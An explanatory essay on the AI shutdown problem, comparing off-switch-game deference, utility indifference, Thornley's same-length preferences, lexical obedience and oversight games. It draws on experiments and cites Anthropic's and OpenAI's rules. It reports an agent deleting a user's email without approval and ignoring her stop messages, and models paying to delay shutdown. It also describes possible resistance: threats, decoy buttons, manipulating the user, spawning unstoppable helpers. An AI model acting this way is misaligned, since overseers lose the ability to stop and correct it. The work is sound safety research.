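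Yue blamed compaction, in which an agent condenses a long conversation to make room for more. The size of her inbox triggered this, and her original instruction was lost. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records the same explanation. The lost instruction accounts for the agent starting to delete without approval, but not for it ignoring three new messages. The published accounts don't establish whether the model processed those messages before issuing its next commands, and they don't name the model.

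The agent later told her, "I violated it. You're right to be upset", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. It didn't claim that she had been mistaken, but this is only weak evidence about why it disobeyed, since language models readily apologize when a user is angry.

Perez also analyzed 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop of any kind in about 80 percent of them. Where a stop had been possible, either the legal authority to order it or the technical means to carry it out was missing. These figures don't show how often systems disregard commands they have received, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that.

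### The missing experiment

No study seems to have isolated doubt about the human as a cause of disregarding stop commands. The experiments vary the instructions, the task and the threat to the model, but not how reliable the person appears to be.

Researchers could easily test whether a model disregards stop commands because it doubts the human. They could give it the same task and stop command each time, but vary the record of the user's past decisions. One user would have a history of stopping work that was going well, another of letting bad work continue, and a third of getting both right. A model that reasoned like the robot in the off-switch game, and expected its work to be useful, would disregard the first user most. It would have no such reason to disregard the second, because her failures to stop bad work don't make her "stop" any less informative. If the model treated all three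 alike, it might be following its developer's published rules or just finishing the task. Repeating the test with no task left to finish would help to tell which.

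## Which designs keep a stop command binding when the robot doubts the human?

Designers can ask which designs would keep a robot obeying stop commands even if it doubted the human, whether or not current AI systems discount commands for that reason. The hard case for any design is a robot that is sure the stop is a mistake. Designers need to know whether that robot would obey, and what the human would lose if it obeyed but was right.

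### Changing the numbers

The robot in the off-switch game defers when |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β). A designer who wants more deference can set a minimum for the robot's uncertainty σ, cap the irrationality β it may assume, or have it treat the human as perfectly rational.

Suppose Robbie has read so many reviews that his σ for a hotel is down to 5, and Harriet's β really is 10. This is how large his estimate of the booking's value can get before he stops asking her:

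| Change to Robbie's model | Largest estimate at which he still asks |
|---|---|
| None | 1.25 |
| β capped at 5 | 2.5 |
| σ kept at 20 or above | 20 |
| Both | 40 |
| Harriet treated as rational | No limit |

These designs can all leave Harriet worse off. If Robbie's original belief was accurate and his estimate is 10, Harriet loses about 2.3 on average when he asks her, because her mistaken stops lose more than her correct ones save.

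Capping β does little by itself, because σ keeps shrinking as the robot learns. The cap also applies to people who really are unreliable, so a strict one would make a car driving a toddler to preschool take the toddler's judgement seriously. Benavoli and colleagues propose that the robot accept that a person may be unable to rank two options, which is sometimes a better way to lower β.

The floor works better, but any fixed floor fails once the estimate is large enough, so the robot bypasses people on the actions it considers most important. A designer could instead make the floor grow with the estimate. If σ never falls below |μ|, the robot asks Harriet about everything it values at more than 2β, which is 20 in this example, and bypasses her only on smaller matters. The robot can then never be more than 84 percent sure that an action is good.

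This relies on people making fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If Harriet errs at a fixed rate, a robot whose uncertainty (σ) equals its estimate of the action's value bypasses her once that rate passes about 7 percent, whatever the stakes. The robot must also consider it possible that the action is harmful, which Carey's robot with the wrong sign ruled out.

A robot that treats Harriet as rational avoids the limit, since it can never conclude that a stop is a mistake. But it also takes her mistaken approvals as proof that an action is good for her, a danger Freedman and Gleave warned of. In Russell's original hotel example, if Harriet errs 10 percent of the time, about 7 percent of her approvals are for bookings that are bad for her.

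One mistaken approval is enough to undo the deference that the assumption was meant to protect. The next time Robbie considers a hotel that she approved by mistake, he sees nothing to gain by asking, so even the slightest downside to interrupting her makes him book it. If she still says "stop", he has already given that answer a probability of zero, so Bayes' theorem does not define what he should believe next.

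### Compensating the robot for a stop

A robot hard-wired to obey, as in Carey's game, stops when commanded but still has a reason to avoid receiving the command. Utility indifference, which Soares and colleagues examined in 2015, tries to remove that reason by adding utility to compensate the robot for being stopped.

Suppose the robot expects a payoff of 10 if the human lets it continue and 0 if she stops it. The designer adds 10 to its payoff after a stop, so it expects the same either way and gains nothing by hiding the switch or talking her out of using it. Once the command has arrived, the compensation is fixed and only a penalty for staying on still affects the robot's choice, so it shuts down even if it is certain that she has made a mistake. Because the compensation goes to the robot, a mistaken stop still loses the human whatever the action was worth to her.

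Carey and Everitt prove that this design works under four conditions:

- The human still asks for a shutdown whenever she should.
- The robot is still able to obey, whatever it did earlier.
- Each instruction always has some chance of being given.
- Shutting down does no net harm.

The second condition is the weak point because the robot plans as if the stop command will never come. It may therefore hand work to other programs that ignore stop commands, and it has no reason to maintain equipment needed only during a shutdown.

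A variant called causal indifference has the robot prepare for both instructions while ignoring its own influence on which one it gets. This robot has a reason to keep the switch working and to avoid creating helpers that won't stop, but it has no reason to tell the human what she needs to know to give the right command.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt's proposal, shutdown instructability, adds two requirements to obedience. The robot must ensure that the human is vigilant, meaning that she asks for a shutdown whenever continuing looks worse to her than stopping, given what she can see. The robot must also be cautious, meaning that shutting it down does no net harm on average. Without caution, a robot could obey every command and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

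Carey and Everitt prove that a robot with all three properties does the human no harm on average. When carrying on would be worse than shutting down, the human says "stop" and the robot shuts down. In all other cases, carrying on is at least as good as shutting down. Since shutting down does no net harm, the average effect on her can't be negative.

The guarantee doesn't depend on the robot's opinion of a stop command, and it holds even when the human stops the robot by mistake. She can ask for a shutdown far more often than she needs to and still count as vigilant. The guarantee breaks when she misses a stop that was needed. In the off-switch game, by contrast, wrong stops led the robot to bypass people.

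But a robot can do no harm and still be useless. If Harriet vetoed every hotel, she would count as vigilant, and Robbie would be worth 0 to her, compared with 18 when she answers correctly.

A robot that knows exactly when to shut down can still leave its user worse off by disobeying her. Carey and Everitt consider a chatbot that has worked out what its user wants. It manipulates her into giving the wrong command and then does the opposite, so it shuts down whenever it should. But if she changes her mind and just wants to be obeyed, the chatbot is worth −1 to her, while shutting it down would be worth 0. They prove that the robot's obedience and the user's vigilance together are exactly what protects her against such changes, as long as the changes don't make her less vigilant.

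Such a robot is hard to build because whether the human is vigilant and the robot cautious depends on what is really good for the human. An algorithm that enforces both properties needs her true utility function, and a designer who knew that function would have little need for her instructions. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of her or favoring actions that are easy to reverse. They expect some of these to fall short because the proof requires her to be vigilant with probability one.

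### A robot with no preference about when it shuts down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley looks for simpler conditions that don't mention human values. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems about why the problem is hard:

1. Under some ordinary-looking conditions, a robot that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it. One that prefers the opposite will try to get it pressed.
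2. A robot with complete preferences, meaning that it can rank any two outcomes or call them exactly equal, will usually have a preference about the button. Suppose it can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and always prefers more facts in a run of a given length. Of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, it can lack a preference in at most six.
3. The more patient a robot is, the more it will sacrifice to control the button. If it would give up 50 facts now for 101 later, it may also give up 50 facts now to prevent the shutdown that would stop it from finding the 101.

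Developers could train a robot to dislike tampering with its shutdown button, but Thornley doubts anyone could confirm that the training had worked. A robot can interfere with a shutdown in many ways, such as hiding its behavior, making threats or building a decoy button. It might learn to avoid only the methods that came up in training, or its aversion might be outweighed when the stakes were high enough.

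*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that the first theorem describes a robot that nobody has asked to stop. A request to shut down warns the robot that carrying on may end badly, which can change its preference, just as a dog that wants to eat something disgusting drops it when told to. This is essentially the off-switch game's answer, and it has the same weakness, because a robot that is convinced the request is a mistake won't take it as much of a warning. The paper's other point is stronger. A robot might value respecting a request in itself, whatever it thinks of the reasons behind it. But we would again face the problem of confirming that training has produced such a robot.

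Thornley's own solution, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), is to train robots to have preferences only between "trajectories" of the same length, where a trajectory is roughly the robot's life up to shutdown. The robot's preferences are therefore incomplete. It may prefer one short life to another, but it has no preference between a short life and a long one, however good or bad either is. In practice, it picks between them at random.

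Together with some further conditions, this implies that the robot never pays a cost to change when it is likely to be shut down. Thornley's example is a robot that cares only about making paperclips and can either allow a shutdown or resist it:

| | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) |
| Resist | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) |

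An ordinary robot resists the shutdown because resisting yields 1.8 paperclips on average, instead of 1.2. Thornley's robot compares the options within each column. Allowing the shutdown yields one more paperclip in both columns, so the robot doesn't resist.

Under this design, the stop command stays binding even if the robot doubts the human's judgement or has a bad goal. This is an advantage over every version of the off-switch game.

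However, this protection covers only shutdown. When Harriet vetoes a hotel, Robbie keeps running for just as long as before. The design allows him any preference between outcomes in which he runs equally long, so he may prefer to book the hotel anyway. The argument also assumes that resisting has some downside for the robot. Thornley thinks it almost always does, which is plausible for disabling a switch, but a robot that receives the stop command as a message can ignore it without any effort.

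Thornley discusses other exceptions. The robot might happen to build its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button, so he recommends having several buttons. It might also create other agents that resist shutdown, but he argues that the easiest agents to make are exact copies, which would share the robot's indifference to when they are shut down.

### What the indifference loses

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that this design gives up too much. In its example, a robot in a small grid can collect two coins and can press a button to keep running for five steps instead of two. An ordinary robot presses the button and collects both coins. Thornley's robot chooses between the two run lengths at random and often misses a coin, and it would do the same if the longer run offered a thousand coins. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* compares this robot to a tax dodger who reasons that,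 whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off if he hasn't paid.

Thornley considers a similar comparison and replies that his robot isn't making a mistake, because it doesn't prefer the longer life. That defends the robot's reasoning, but the human who wants the coins may well prefer that the robot live longer.

A related problem affects planning, because Thornley extends his condition so that the robot maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each run length is. In his example, the robot can earn the user $1 now or $3 at the next step, with a 1 percent chance of being shut down in between. It sensibly waits for the $3. But if it weighted both run lengths equally, it would also wait with a 99 percent chance of shutdown, when waiting is worth 3 cents on average. A designer could give the shorter run more weight, but would have to do so in advance.

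Early tests of the training are encouraging. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards shutdownable agents*, gave language models less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. They then tested two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on new problems in which the model could pay to delay its shutdown. Paying always raised the expected score, but lowered the score for any given length:

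| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen: average probability of paying | 62% | 30% |
| Llama: average probability of paying | 42% | 23% |
| Qwen: problems where paying was its likeliest choice | 59% | 1% |
| Llama: problems where paying was its likeliest choice | 53% | 0% |

A 30 percent chance of interfering is still far from zero. In an earlier experiment in which a smaller Llama model could influence a human overseer, training reduced the rate only from 91 to 47 percent. Llama-3.1-8B also generalized too broadly and became reluctant to affect its shutdown even when doing so was better for every run length. By Cullen and colleagues' measure, training didn't make the models worse at the task, but they compared each run only with the best run of the same length. They acknowledge that this leaves out the loss in the coin example.

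### Putting obedience before everything else

A more direct approach is to make obeying a stop command more important to the robot than any task. If obedience just has a high value, say 100, the robot will disobey for a task worth 101. Benavoli and colleagues therefore put obedience in a separate, higher tier. The robot compares its options by whether they obey the command, and considers the value of the task only to break ties. Mathematicians call such preferences non-Archimedean, because no amount of the lesser good adds up to the greater one.

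A robot with these preferences obeys a stop command however sure it is that the human is wrong, so there is no limit to how much she can lose from a mistaken stop. Benavoli and colleagues show that these preferences solve the shutdown problem in their model, where the human gives the instruction before the robot moves. They acknowledge that a robot would have difficulty learning them from people's choices, because whether a person prefers shutdown depends on the instruction she gives.

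If the robot can act before Harriet speaks, ranking obedience first isn't enough, because the robot can talk her out of saying "stop" and continue its task without disobeying her. Strict priority also causes trouble when the robot might mishear a command. The robot would give up any amount of useful work to reduce that chance by one in a billion, so it could spend all day checking its microphone instead of doing its task.

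### When the robot can choose not to ask

The designs so far mostly deal with a single stop. *The Oversight Game*, by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, considers a long series of decisions. At each step the robot either acts or asks, while the human either trusts it or checks. She can change or stop an action only if the robot asks and she checks in the same step, so she cannot override the robot when it chooses to act.

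The main guarantee is that if the robot gains by acting instead of asking at some step, the human doesn't lose. This requires the two players' incentives to be linked in a particular way, and the human must not benefit just from being asked more often. Giving both players identical rewards is the easiest way to meet these conditions, and the guarantee is then obvious. If their rewards differ slightly, the human can lose a little, and small differences add up over a long game. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a private difference of at most 0.1 in each player's reward allows the human to lose up to 40.

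A robot that is sure a stop would be a mistake can choose not to ask the human. The design restrains it by penalizing actions that the designer has listed as unsafe. This works even if the robot has a low opinion of the human's judgment, but only if the list is correct.

In one experiment, a robot had learned a route through a grid before the designers added lava to it. The simulated human knew which moves were dangerous but not where the robot was going, and corrected it by picking a safe move at random. The pair learned to avoid the lava completely, with the robot asking and the human checking about 28 percent of the time. In a second experiment, two language models played the robot and the human in tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The robot learned to ask at 99.4 percent of the risky steps and at 3.9 percent of the safe ones.

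The lava result is useful because the robot had good reason to consult the human even though she was very bad at the task. A robot that judged her only by her sense of direction would have ignored her. But she was never wrong about danger, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when her stop commands are mistaken.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Developers of language models can also write the rule down and train models to follow it. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine its legitimate overseers' ability to correct it, retrain it or shut it down. Claude may say that it disagrees, and may refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it may not lie, sabotage work or copy itself elsewhere to avoid being stopped.

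Anthropic wants Claude's commitment to obey a stop command to hold even when Claude is confident in its own judgement, which is when the off-switch game's robot stops deferring. Training is imperfect, so a model could end up with bad values or false beliefs without knowing it, and people can't yet reliably check whether this has happened. Anthropic accepts that Claude will sometimes submit when resisting would have been better.

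OpenAI's December 2025 Model Spec prohibits models from adopting goals of their own, such as self-preservation or evading shutdown. Under its rules, when a user's instructions conflict, the later one replaces the earlier one, so "stop" overrides the original task. OpenAI is also concerned that a model may pursue the wrong objective because of faulty training or a misunderstood request.

These rules describe how the companies want their models to behave. The models in the shutdown experiments often carried on anyway, at least when the instructions were unclear.

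### When a stop shouldn't bind

Some overrides are easy to defend. Carey and Everitt point out that abruptly switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and that users sometimes make harmful requests that designers should prevent the system from following. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* requires obedience only in specified circumstances, because resisting shutdown may be acceptable in some tasks. It focuses mainly on robots whose actions would lead to a catastrophe.

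It is harder to justify letting the robot decide for itself whether a stop is mistaken. Suppose it overrides people only when it is very sure, and is right 99 times out of 100. If each correct override gains 10 units of value, allowing overrides is worthwhile as long as the one wrong override does less than 990 units of harm. That may be true of hotel bookings. But the designer would need to know that the robot is right that often, and the robot's own confidence is poor evidence for this, as Carey's faulty robot showed. An initial period of obedience, like the one Milli and colleagues propose, would give the designer some evidence, but only about situations that came up during that period.

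The loss from a mistaken stop also depends on how easily people can undo the stop. If Harriet can restart Robbie a minute later, she loses only a minute, so even a very accurate robot gains little by overruling her. She could lose far more if the stop cut off a hospital's power. Designers can reduce that loss, while still letting her stop the system, by having it hand over control before it shuts down.

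People can settle most of the defensible exceptions to obeying a stop command before the robot starts work, including who may use the switch and what the machine must do to stop safely. For example, the designers of a self-driving car can give a switch to a parent or a remote operator but not to a toddler. The car then doesn't need to judge how rational its passenger is.
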